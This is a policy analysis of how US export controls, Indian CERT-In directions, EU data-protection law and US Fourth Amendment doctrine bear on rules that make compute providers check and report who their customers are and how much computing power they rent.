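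Until November, American export law largely did not cover the supply of computing capacity through the cloud. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS concluded in 2009 that the export regulations did not apply to this service, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The new rule narrows that position but does not abandon it, because it regulates what happens to the chip, not the cloud service itself.

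This approach seems to leave out data centers in the United States. A chip that stays there has not been exported, and the export regulations use "transfer (in-country)" for a change of use or user inside a foreign country. Under this rule, a Chinese company would then need a license to rent 5,000 chips in Johor but not in Virginia.

Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new American chips. An application will presumably have to identify the customers and how much computing power they get. BIS could therefore learn a good deal about a data center's business without requiring regular reports on its customers.

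The one regular report the rule requires concerns chip shipments. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion high there. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if certain reports are filed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the exempt companies must file these reports monthly, whereas Morrison Foerster interprets the rule as requiring whoever exports or transfers the chips to file them. If the law firm is right, the reports are unlikely to reveal much about cloud customers, since a chip seller normally knows where its chips went but not who rents them.

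The exemption would create what *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) calls a two-tier environment in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and easier terms for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But it appears to cover only the country-based requirement, so an American company with a data center in Singapore would still need to know whether it was supplying a large amount of computing power to a Chinese firm.

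### Checking who owns the customer

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or the embargoed countries. Garekar expects that every data center in Singapore will have to audit its clients' ownership to make sure none are shell companies or subsidiaries of Chinese parents.

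These checks are wider than the licensing test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. An operator could record that in two lines. "Any" ownership could include a venture fund in Shanghai with a 4% stake or an individual investor in Beirut, though neither would make the customer a Chinese or Lebanese company. The 2024 draft cloud rule, by contrast, set an ownership threshold of 25%.

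Smaller stakes can matter because several together may amount to control, and because a company can disguise its real parent. But an operator could first identify the ultimate parent and ask about minority owners only if the answer looked doubtful. If BIS expects a full ownership chart from every customer, operators will collect personal information about many investors whose stakes don't affect whether a license is needed.

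Chip sellers also have to check whether a data center will serve Chinese companies. They can only find out by asking the operator, which can expose its commercially valuable customer list to a second company. The operator could instead certify how much computing power it supplies to companies covered by the rule, without naming its other customers. The same approach could work for resellers, which matter because the rule also covers indirect access.

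BIS also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls. This gives foreign governments a reason to run their own checks on data centers' customers, and any records they collected would fall under their own retention and access laws. Singapore's ministries said in November that they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies.

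Buyers in China have a related duty. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended a presumption of denial for certain chip licenses and introduced case-by-case review. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, is that the recipient use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The resulting customer files would ordinarily stay with the recipient rather than go to an American agency.

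### A threshold that needs no workload data

The remote access rule applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

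12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's account of an earlier export rule that BIS has now rescinded, supports the per-chip figure. It equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which is also 15,800 TPP each. Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are faster, so around 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, would reach it.

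This threshold is low for frontier training. Based on Heim and colleagues' estimate, 760 H100s would need more than 19 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. But BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and 760 chips can serve a model to a great many users.

An auditor can check the threshold with an inventory of the data center, the customer's order and the chip's published specifications. The auditor doesn't need to see the customer's code or data, or know whether the chips are training a model. The calculation doesn't require usage logs either, because TPP measures speed.

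Deciding which chips to add together is the difficult part. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on how this aggregation works, and that operators consider separating the computing they supply to covered customers from the rest. If operators must also add up what they supply to different covered customers, they will need to know the parent companies of even small customers, since ten orders of 80 chips would together exceed the threshold.

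### An exception that depends on use

A separate exception covers "commercial recommender systems," which select the products or videos to show someone. BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security. Online retailers and social media companies use these systems, and Garekar mentions Sea Limited and TikTok's local operations as possible beneficiaries of the exception.

According to the rule's summary, the exception depends on the system rather than the company, which makes it harder to check. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, also develops large language models. If it rented 5,000 chips for recommendations, the operator could confirm the number of chips from its own records, but not what they were used for. A customer could also start with a recommender system and later use the same chips for a language model.

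Detectors based on power use or chip counters offer limited help because they are built to identify training, and recommender systems involve both training and inference. A detector would instead have to recognize the type of model. Network traffic might help, but inspecting it could expose trade secrets.

An operator could ask the customer to certify how it will use the compute and promise in the contract not to change that use. The operator could then investigate only if something contradicted the certificate, such as an order for an unusual cluster. A customer could lie, but inspecting code would expose every honest customer's trade secrets. Customers unwilling to discuss their use could instead apply for a license through the operator, although BIS would probably ask about use too.

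BIS could avoid the question by removing the exception, so that only capacity and headquarters mattered, but more legitimate businesses would then need licenses. Keeping the exception gives operators and officials a reason to ask what customers are doing with their machines.

### Five years of export records

Part 762 of the export regulations requires companies to keep records of covered transactions, including contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records. Companies must generally keep them for five years from the latest of several events, such as the export, a known reexport or the end of the transaction. These records seem to include an operator's notes on a customer's ownership when the notes support a decision about whether a license is needed.

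If BIS treats a rental service as part of the transaction, the five-year retention period would start only when the service ends. An operator that serves a customer from 2027 to 2032 would then have to keep the ownership file until 2037. Part 762 sets five years as a minimum and doesn't require deletion afterward. Once an agency has asked for a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without the agency's written permission.

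Operators also have good reason to keep files on customers that turned out to be harmless, because the files show that they checked. A rule aimed at Chinese companies could therefore leave a data center holding years of ownership records about Indonesian banks and Brazilian universities. BIS could reduce these holdings by accepting a short record of the check instead of copies of every document. The record would list the customer's ultimate parent, the evidence consulted and the date.

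Part 762 governs the copies that companies keep. Federal law separately restricts the disclosure of information that companies file for export-control purposes, as the section on United States law explains.

### The 2024 proposal on models and clusters

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have applied to compute providers as owners of hardware, regardless of what they knew about their customers. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* covered American companies and individuals that were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months, and those that had or planned to acquire a very large cluster. A cluster counted if its network carried more than 300 gigabits per second and its theoretical peak speed exceeded 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to roughly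 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format.

Companies would have notified BIS every quarter, and BIS would then have sent them questions on topics including security, ownership of model weights and safety test results. The proposal would not have required cloud companies to report their customers' identities or individual workloads. A cloud company with a qualifying cluster would have reported the cluster, and an American developer renting it would have reported its own training run.

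BIS based its proposed rule on the Defense Production Act, which restricts disclosure of the information the government collects under it. But the direct instruction to collect these reports came from Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked, and BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. Companies have no duty to file the reports now, though a later administration might be able to revive them because the revocation left the Act in place.

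### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority to control access to restricted chips over a network, much as it controls their shipment. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it has not become law. The Act would give remote access controls a firmer legal basis than the November rule, which has to regulate access through the movement and use of the chip. It could also support controls on chips inside the United States. The bill creates no reporting requirement and adds no limits on what Commerce may collect, how long anyone may keep it, or who may see it. Commerce would decide these matters when it wrote the regulations, within existing export law.

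A House draft from the same month, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (Gottheimer, 2026), would have Commerce require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The companies would have to give the verification to the intelligence community and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency if an entity "associated with" a specified foreign entity was using their service. The draft takes its definition of "specified foreign entity" from the tax code, where the term covers, among others, companies and citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

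The draft's title refers to training AI models, but the duties don't mention training and have no minimum amount of compute. A Chinese student in Berlin who rented one machine for a course project could apparently end up in an intelligence file. The draft doesn't define "associated with" either, so a cautious provider might also report a German company with a Chinese distributor.

Commerce would also have to tell Congress each year how cloud customers use the services, what percentage are specified foreign entities, and what share of those have malicious intent. Providers could supply the customer count from verified identities. Use and intent are much harder to determine, and Commerce might demand more information about workloads to do so. The draft doesn't limit the data that providers may collect for verification, set a deletion date, or restrict what the agencies may do with the data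 they receive. Commerce would have 180 days to write regulations and could add protections there, but the draft wouldn't require it to.

Gottheimer's draft would share fewer people's data than a rule that sent every file to the government. But it would share those people's data without the specific request from an investigator that the 2024 cloud rule requires.

Three broader proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, mainly target developers of advanced models. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

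### India's rules for customer files

India adopted a broad record-keeping duty for a different purpose. On April 28, 2022, its Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, issued directions to help it investigate cyberattacks. They apply to data centers, cloud companies, firms that rent out virtual servers, and virtual private network (VPN) services, which hide a user's IP address behind their own. For each customer, these companies must record:

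- A verified name, address and contact number.
- The dates of the rental and the purpose of hiring the service.
- The IP addresses allotted to the customer.
- The email address, IP address and time used at registration.
- The customer's "ownership pattern".

Under the rules of CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, compute providers must keep their file on each customer for at least five years after the customer leaves. Organizations must also keep their system logs for a rolling 180 days. CERT-In can order companies to hand over information for responding to or preventing cyber incidents.

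CERT-In's list includes the IP addresses allotted to customers, which investigators need and the draft American cloud rule omits. CERT-In also set a shorter retention period for detailed logs than for identity records, which the American draft does not do. But the directions cover both Indian and foreign customers, and they set no minimum rental size and no maximum retention period. The "purpose" field may also be of little use, since an attacker who rents a server is unlikely to state the real purpose.

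VPN companies objected most strongly, because many promise customers that they keep no records of activity. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their physical servers from India in mid-2022, and Proton VPN followed in September. An Indian minister had said that companies unwilling to follow the rules could leave. Cloud companies had invested more in local data centers and mostly stayed, while trade groups representing large technology firms asked for changes. SnTHostings, a small Indian hosting company, challenged the directions in the Delhi High Court.

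CERT-In made some concessions but kept the five-year retention period. It explained that the VPN duties didn't apply to companies' internal networks, and that firms could store logs abroad if they could produce them when asked. It also postponed enforcement for smaller businesses, and the duty to verify customers' details, from June to September 2022. Several of the departing VPN companies continued to offer Indian IP addresses through servers in places such as Singapore and London.

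## What does European data-protection law require of such reporting?

European data-protection law would govern any reporting scheme an EU country set up for its compute providers. It also binds American providers that serve people in Europe, even when an American rule requires them to collect or hand over data. The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above it and protects private life (Article 7) and personal data (Article 8). The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can annul EU laws that breach the Charter, and national courts must follow its rulings when reviewing national laws.

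### The GDPR's principles

Article 5(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) makes purpose limitation (point b), data minimization (point c) and the retention limit (point e) legal duties. Under point (b), an organization may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". In *Principles of Data Protection*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes a strict view of data minimization, under which a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means.

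Under point (e), if an EU country required providers to keep customer files for at least two years, providers would normally have to delete the files once the two years ended, unless they had another valid reason to keep them. The 2024 American draft would let providers keep the files forever.

Every use of personal data also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. A provider that reported customers under a European law would rely on the basis for legal obligations. But Article 6(3) limits this basis to obligations under EU law or the law of an EU country, so an American rule doesn't count. A company running a data center in Frankfurt that investigates its customers' owners because of the November 2026 export rule would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests" and weigh its need for the data against the interests of the people concerned. Keeping access to American chips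 is a serious interest, but it would justify recording a customer's ultimate parent more easily than keeping a file on every minority investor.

Article 23 allows EU and national lawmakers to restrict some GDPR rights for national security, defense, crime prevention and other important public aims. For example, a country could bar a provider from telling a customer that it had reported them. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the law must, where relevant, specify its purposes, the categories of data, the storage periods and the safeguards against abuse. Lawmakers can limit the Article 5 principles only where those principles correspond to the restricted rights, so they can't use Article 23 to remove the data minimization requirement altogether.

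### What falls outside

The GDPR protects living people, so it does not cover most of what a provider knows about a corporate customer. Companies have some protection from trade-secret law and from a general principle, recognized by the EU's Court of Justice, that authorities may not interfere arbitrarily or disproportionately in anyone's private activities, including a company's. A company can therefore challenge an excessive demand for its data, though courts usually apply a less strict test than they do for personal data.

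The EU treaties leave national security to the member countries, and an intelligence agency that gathers data by its own means generally falls outside the GDPR. But in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applies when a government requires telecommunications companies to keep data or pass it to security agencies, because the companies themselves are processing the data. The same reasoning would cover a requirement that compute providers report their customers, so a government could not avoid review by calling the requirement a security measure.

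EU member countries want to exempt data retention for national security from EU law, according to *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, could still review such measures.

Different laws can also apply to the provider's and the government's copies of a report. The GDPR covers the provider's copy and would normally cover one held by an export-control agency in an EU country. A separate 2016 directive governs the data that police and prosecutors use to fight crime.

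### The proportionality test

A law that requires companies to store or report personal data interferes with Charter rights, so it must meet the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), applied them to an EU directive of 2006 on telephone and internet records. The directive made companies keep data showing who contacted whom, when, for how long, from where and with what equipment, but not what they said. Each country could choose a period between 6 and 24 months. The Court's reasoning followed roughly these steps:

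1. **Legal basis.** A law must provide for the interference, in clear and precise terms. The directive was a law, but the Court found its rules too vague about how far the interference went.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The measure must pursue an objective of general interest. Fighting serious crime qualified. The measure must also leave the essence of the right intact, which the directive did because it excluded the content of communications.
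3. **Suitability.** The measure must be able to help achieve the aim. This is a low bar. The Court accepted that the records gave investigators extra opportunities, even though criminals could use anonymous services instead.
4. **Strict necessity.** The measure must go no further than the aim requires. The directive failed here because it covered practically the entire European population, including people with no link to serious crime, however remote. It also set the same minimum of six months for every category of data, regardless of how useful each was.
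5. **Safeguards.** The law must protect people against misuse of their data. The directive didn't require a court or independent body to approve access, and it set no objective criterion for limiting the number of officials who could use the data. Its security rules were too weak for such a large and sensitive collection.

The Court declared the whole directive invalid. It treated retention and official access as separate interferences, so a government must justify making a provider store data even if no official ever looks at it.

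### How the Court has applied the test since

The day after the judgment, the Swedish telecommunications company Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop retaining data and delete what it had, according to Jusletter IT, a legal journal. Sweden's own retention law was still in force, and the resulting dispute became the next major case. The table lists the main rulings in order.

| Ruling | Data | Period | Holding |
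|---|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | All users' telephone and internet traffic and location data | 6 to 24 months | EU directive invalid |
| *Tele2 and Watson* (2016) | Similar data under Swedish and British law | 6 months in Sweden, up to 12 in Britain | No general retention to fight crime; targeted retention allowed for serious crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | Traffic, location, IP address and identity data under French and Belgian law | 1 year | Permissible retention depends on the data's sensitivity and the aim |
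| *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) | Airline booking records, including contact, payment and baggage details | 5 years | EU directive valid only on a narrow reading |
| *WM and Sovim* (2022) | Beneficial owners' names, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stakes | Life of the company plus 5 to 10 years | Access for the general public invalid |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | IP addresses and matching identities of suspected copyright infringers | 1 year for IP addresses under French law | General retention of IP addresses allowed for ordinary crime, under strict separation |

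*Tele2 and Watson* extended the 2014 reasoning to national laws. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in its press release, *The Members States may not impose a general obligation to retain data* (2016), that countries could still order targeted retention. Such a law must limit the categories of data, the means of communication and the people it covers, and the retention period.

In 2020 the Court loosened this position in a ruling on the French and Belgian laws. It allowed countries to require general retention of traffic and location data during a genuine threat to national security. It permitted general retention of source IP addresses, which show where a connection came from, to fight serious crime, but only for a strictly necessary period. It also allowed general retention of names and other basic identity data to fight any crime, because such data alone reveals little about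 a person's private life.

The same judgment also dealt with a French requirement that hosting companies keep data on the people who used their services. The Court held that the GDPR, read with the Charter, forbids a general and indiscriminate duty of this kind. The case law therefore isn't limited to telephone companies and may also apply to compute providers.

The 2024 case concerned a French agency that warns people who share copyrighted files online and can refer them for prosecution. The Court accepted general retention of IP addresses for this ordinary offense as long as providers keep them in "watertight" separation from other kinds of data, so that nobody can combine them into a profile. Mildebrath and González Vidal report a dispute over whether the judgment reversed earlier doctrine or applies only to one unusual system. Some scholars they cite think the Court underestimated how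 easily authorities could combine the data and draw inferences from it.

EU law let national authorities keep every airline passenger's record for five years, with names masked after six months. In the airline ruling, the Court accepted the first six months but held that authorities could not keep a passenger's record any longer without objective evidence of a risk. It also restricted the system to terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel, and barred self-learning software from changing the criteria used to screen passengers.

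*WM and Sovim* concerned who could see the data. Since 2018, EU law had required countries to let any member of the public look up the owners of companies, to deter money laundering. The Court struck down this public access because strangers could use the registers to profile someone's wealth and investments, and owners could hardly defend themselves once copies had spread. Authorities kept their access, as did businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, such as banks.

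### Identity and ownership of compute customers

An EU country could probably require compute providers to record every customer's verified name and contact details, given the 2020 ruling on identity data. The American industry's objection that skilled attackers would buy stolen identities would be unlikely to defeat such a law at the suitability stage, because the Court accepted telephone records even though people could evade them in similar ways. The objection would be stronger at the necessity stage, where a government would have to explain what each further field adds. The American draft's file also contains payment details, and a credit card or cryptocurrency wallet can reveal much more about a person than a name does.

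*WM and Sovim* suggests that a public register of large compute customers' beneficial owners would probably fail the test, but that a confidential file for officials could pass.

After the ruling, several countries closed their registers to the general public. Cloud companies don't have the automatic access that banks have, so they may have to ask customers for ownership documents, which creates more copies of the data that the Court wanted to keep out of general circulation.

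### Access logs and IP addresses

The Court allowed general retention of IP addresses partly because an address may be the only clue to who committed an offense online. This reasoning supports keeping records of who rented which server address, which the American draft doesn't expressly require. It gives less support to the draft's running log of customers' own logins.

If an EU country copied this log requirement into its law, the requirement would probably fail the test. Like the 2006 directive, the draft sets one retention period for every category of data. The provider would keep the log in the same file as names and payment details, so it would not meet the 2024 condition of watertight separation. Without that separation, the government would have to limit the log to fighting serious crime or protecting national security, but the draft permits any lawful access.

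Campaigners against general retention favor a "quick freeze", in which an authority orders a provider to preserve existing data about a particular suspect. The idea suits customers who are still using their accounts when suspicion arises. It does less against an attacker who rents a server for an afternoon, because the provider may have deleted the logs before anyone asks. A short general period for server assignments, combined with freezing orders for everything else, would fit the Court's rulings better than the draft's single long period. (The section on retention deals with how old useful records tend to be.)

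### The size of a training run

A report that a named corporation used 20,000 chips for 90 days contains almost no personal data. Only a company or large institution can afford a frontier training run, so the strict test would apply mainly to the contact person's details. The American draft would add the ultimate beneficial owner and the time of each login, which would bring much more of the report under data-protection law. Neither addition helps establish the run's size.

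The company could still argue that the demand was disproportionate, especially if the government had a less intrusive source. In the EU it partly has one, because the AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP. A report from the compute provider would be easier to defend as a check on developers who fail to notify the Commission than as a routine duplicate.

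### Where telephone and travel records are a poor comparison

The telephone and airline rulings concerned records that exposed the private lives of much of the population. Renting computing power is mostly a business activity, and a list of chip-hours reveals nothing about a person's relationships, movements or phone calls. A high reporting threshold also addresses the Court's objection that most telephone users had no connection with the law's aim, because everyone above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is doing what the government wants to know about, even if they have done nothing wrong.

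A general identity check on cloud customers lacks this advantage, since a student renting one machine has no more connection to cybercrime than an ordinary telephone user. The comparison with *Digital Rights Ireland* is closest for the proxy services that the American draft counts as IaaS, because records of their users' connections can resemble the internet traffic data in that case.

### When coded reports are still personal data

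A provider might hope to avoid these limits by replacing customers' names with codes before it reports. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed such pseudonymized data in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), which arose from the rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. It had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments.

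The Court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient if the coding really prevents that recipient from identifying people. But the duty to inform people arises when the original holder collects their data, and the holder can identify them at that point. The Board therefore had to disclose the planned transfer, whether or not Deloitte could later identify anyone. The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, but *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that the GDPR uses the same definitions.

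Whether a coded compute report counts as personal data for its recipient depends largely on the recipient's powers. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court held that an IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of getting the user's identity from an internet provider. An agency that can order a compute provider to reveal the name behind a code is in a similar position, so it would probably have to treat a coded report on an individual as personal data, while a statistics office without that power might not. In both cases the provider can match codes to names, so it would have to tell customers who receives their data, unless a law under Article 23 allowed it not to.

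### Orders from American authorities

The Commerce Department might order an American cloud company to produce the file of a researcher in Berlin, held by the company's Irish subsidiary. American law can require a US company to produce data it controls abroad. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, EU countries may recognize or enforce a foreign court's or agency's order for personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. These treaties send requests through both countries' authorities and mainly serve criminal investigations, so they offer little help with regular reports on customers.

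Article 48 leaves the GDPR's other grounds for transfer open. The subsidiary would need one of these in addition to a legal basis under Article 6, and the exceptions in Article 49 fit badly:

- *Consent* must be explicit and free. A customer who would lose the service by refusing has little real choice.
- *Important reasons of public interest* count only if EU law or the law of the relevant EU country recognizes the interest. American national security is not enough by itself, though both sides may recognize an interest in stopping a particular cyberattack.
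- *Compelling legitimate interests* can justify only an occasional transfer about a limited number of people, and the company must inform the data-protection authority and the people concerned. A single training report with one contact name might qualify, but a continuing flow of identity files would not.

The company could face penalties in the United States if it refused to transfer the data, and GDPR fines if it complied and the transfer was unlawful. Those fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

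The EU-US Data Privacy Framework offers a partial way around the conflict. In 2023 the European Commission decided that American companies that join the framework protect personal data adequately, so European companies may send them data without further authorization. The decision does not cover transfers to the Commerce Department, but once the American parent has the data, the framework lets it disclose them as far as necessary to meet law-enforcement or national-security requirements. The Irish subsidiary must still respect purpose limitation, however, and a regulator might object if the subsidiary sent customer files to the parent chiefly so that the parent could report them.

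The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework may not last. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that the Court of Justice struck down two predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because American surveillance practices failed to meet EU standards on privacy and redress. In September 2025 the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, rejected a challenge to the current framework by the French politician Philippe Latombe. According to FKKS's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, the court held that US intelligence agencies don't need advance approval for bulk collection if judges can review it afterward. That review is done by the Data Protection Review Court, which the United States created to hear complaints about its intelligence agencies.

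Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025, and the Court of Justice appears not to have ruled yet. In *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, Nash (2025) considers the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington. A compute-reporting rule could weaken it further by giving another part of the American government regular access to Europeans' data. It is also unclear whether a customer could take a complaint about the Commerce Department to a court set up to review intelligence gathering.

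### Proposed changes to European law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The new definition of personal data would have made clear that information is not personal data for an organization merely because someone else could identify the person. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary in favor of the change, a new Article 41a would also have let the Commission specify when pseudonymized data stops being personal. Compute providers and agencies might then have found it easier to exchange pseudonymized reports without the GDPR applying.

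The EU's data-protection authorities opposed both ideas. They argued that the Commission should not decide a matter that determines the scope of data-protection law, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council, which represents the member countries' governments, agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymization. Negotiations on the final text can begin once the European Parliament settles its own position.

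The Court of Justice of the European Union may also relax its limits on retention. On September 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on a Belgian law that requires telecommunications companies to keep data to combat fraud and security breaches. The Court's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), says he would allow general retention of traffic and location data for crime-fighting and other purposes if companies kept the categories in watertight separation throughout. He would still reject the Belgian law, partly because it lets companies decide which data they need and extend the retention period themselves. The American draft gives providers similar freedom. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

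Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital-rights groups, urge the Court to reject the Advocate General's approach in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* (2026). They argue that it would permit the mass retention the Court has resisted since 2014. But they also report his concern that companies now keep several overlapping sets of data, one for each permitted purpose, which increases the risk of breaches. Compute providers would face the same problem if cybersecurity, export-control and AI-safety officials each required a separate archive.

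The Commission is also considering a new EU retention law to replace the 2006 directive. It had suggested it might propose one by the end of June 2026, but in July González Vidal and Mildebrath (2026) reported in *Towards new EU data retention rules* that the Commission had not yet published its assessment of the options. They thought the law's prospects had become less certain because at least one influential country had reservations. Germany has drafted a national law under which internet access providers would store IP addresses for three months. In *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* ("quick freeze instead of general suspicion", 2026), the Pirate Party (Piratenpartei Deutschland) called on parliament to reject the bill.

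The German bill would not cover companies that only rent out computing power, but an EU law might. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* lists hosting providers and cloud storage among the services under discussion. Microsoft has asked the Commission to limit any retention duty to basic subscriber information and traffic data that providers already hold, and to consider exempting providers that serve other businesses where the burden would be disproportionate. That exemption could exclude much of the AI computing market. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, supports common rules but warns that extending them to every company that handles data could amount to mass surveillance.

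## What limits does United States law set on demanding and using the data?

The United States has no general data-protection statute like the GDPR. Anyone who objects to a reporting rule has to rely on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and on several federal statutes that each cover one kind of record or disclosure. These laws mostly apply when data passes from a company to the government or from the government to the public, and they put few limits on what a provider collects or how long it keeps the data.

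### Bank records and the third-party doctrine

The closest precedent for compute reporting is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required banks to keep copies of customers' checks and report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld both requirements. It found that record-keeping alone didn't violate the Fourth Amendment, because the banks kept the copies and investigators still needed a subpoena or other legal process to see them. European courts, by contrast, require governments to justify the storage itself.

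The Court upheld the cash reports as reasonable demands on the banks because the Treasury had authority to ask, the request was specific, and the reports covered unusually large transactions that a bank mostly knew about already. The Court didn't decide whether the reports violated the customers' rights, because none of the depositors who sued claimed to have made such a transaction. Justices Powell and Blackmun, whose votes the majority needed, warned that a significant extension of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records can reveal a person's associations and beliefs and officials could see these reports without asking a judge.

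While the case was under way, the Treasury itself greatly reduced the data that banks had to keep. It exempted checks of $100 or less from copying after its task force found that law enforcement would lose little. A Treasury official estimated that this would exempt 90% of personal checks.

Two years later, in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled on the customer's rights. Treasury agents investigating an illegal whiskey still in Georgia had subpoenaed Mitch Miller's records from two banks, which didn't tell him. The Court held that Miller had no Fourth Amendment right to object, because the records belonged to the banks and he had voluntarily given them the information, taking the risk that they would pass it on. This reasoning became known as the third-party doctrine, and in 1979 the Court applied it to the numbers a telephone customer dials.

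*Miller* doesn't quite settle the matter for compute reports either. The Court noted in a footnote that the agents had used narrowly directed subpoenas and that the case involved no "blanket reporting requirement".

Congress disliked the result and passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978. The Act generally requires federal agencies to notify bank customers and let them object before a bank discloses their records, according to EPIC's *Right to Financial Privacy Act*. It covers only financial institutions, so it does not entitle cloud customers to such notice.

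### When the provider can object

A business also has its own Fourth Amendment rights. Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' details, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the inspection power by five votes to four because hotels had no opportunity for "pre-compliance review", according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. Such a review lets a neutral person examine a demand before the business faces a penalty for refusing it.

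Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, reads the ruling as applying to most government inspection programs and narrowing an older exception for closely regulated industries. The requirement it places on the police is fairly modest. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a Stanford Law School commentary on the case, suggests that something like a subpoena might be enough. The ruling did not change the hotels' duty to keep the register.

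For cloud companies, *Patel* matters most when officials ask follow-up questions. The 2024 draft rule would let the Commerce Department ask such questions after any training report, and it doesn't provide for any review beforehand. A provider that refused to answer would therefore have a good argument under *Patel*. The requirement to file routine reports is easier to defend, since a provider can challenge the regulation in court before the first report is due.

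The right belongs to the provider, however, and customers benefit only if the provider uses it.

### Location histories

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court set the first major limit on the third-party doctrine. Without a warrant, investigators had obtained a week of records showing which cell sites a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search, because the records gave a detailed account of his movements and nobody can use a cell phone without creating such records.

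The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. After a credit union robbery in Virginia, police got a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 meters. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 users and eventually gave police three names. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the data was a search. The government had argued that two hours of data were too little to count as a search, and that users had voluntarily turned the location feature on. The majority replied that obtaining even a small amount of such data is a search, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

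WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that the majority also compared location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. The firm expects courts to extend protection to other cloud-stored material on this basis, although *Miller* remains good law. It also notes that the police first sought further data on all 19 devices and settled for nine only because Google insisted, which shows how much a customer's privacy can depend on the provider's willingness to argue.

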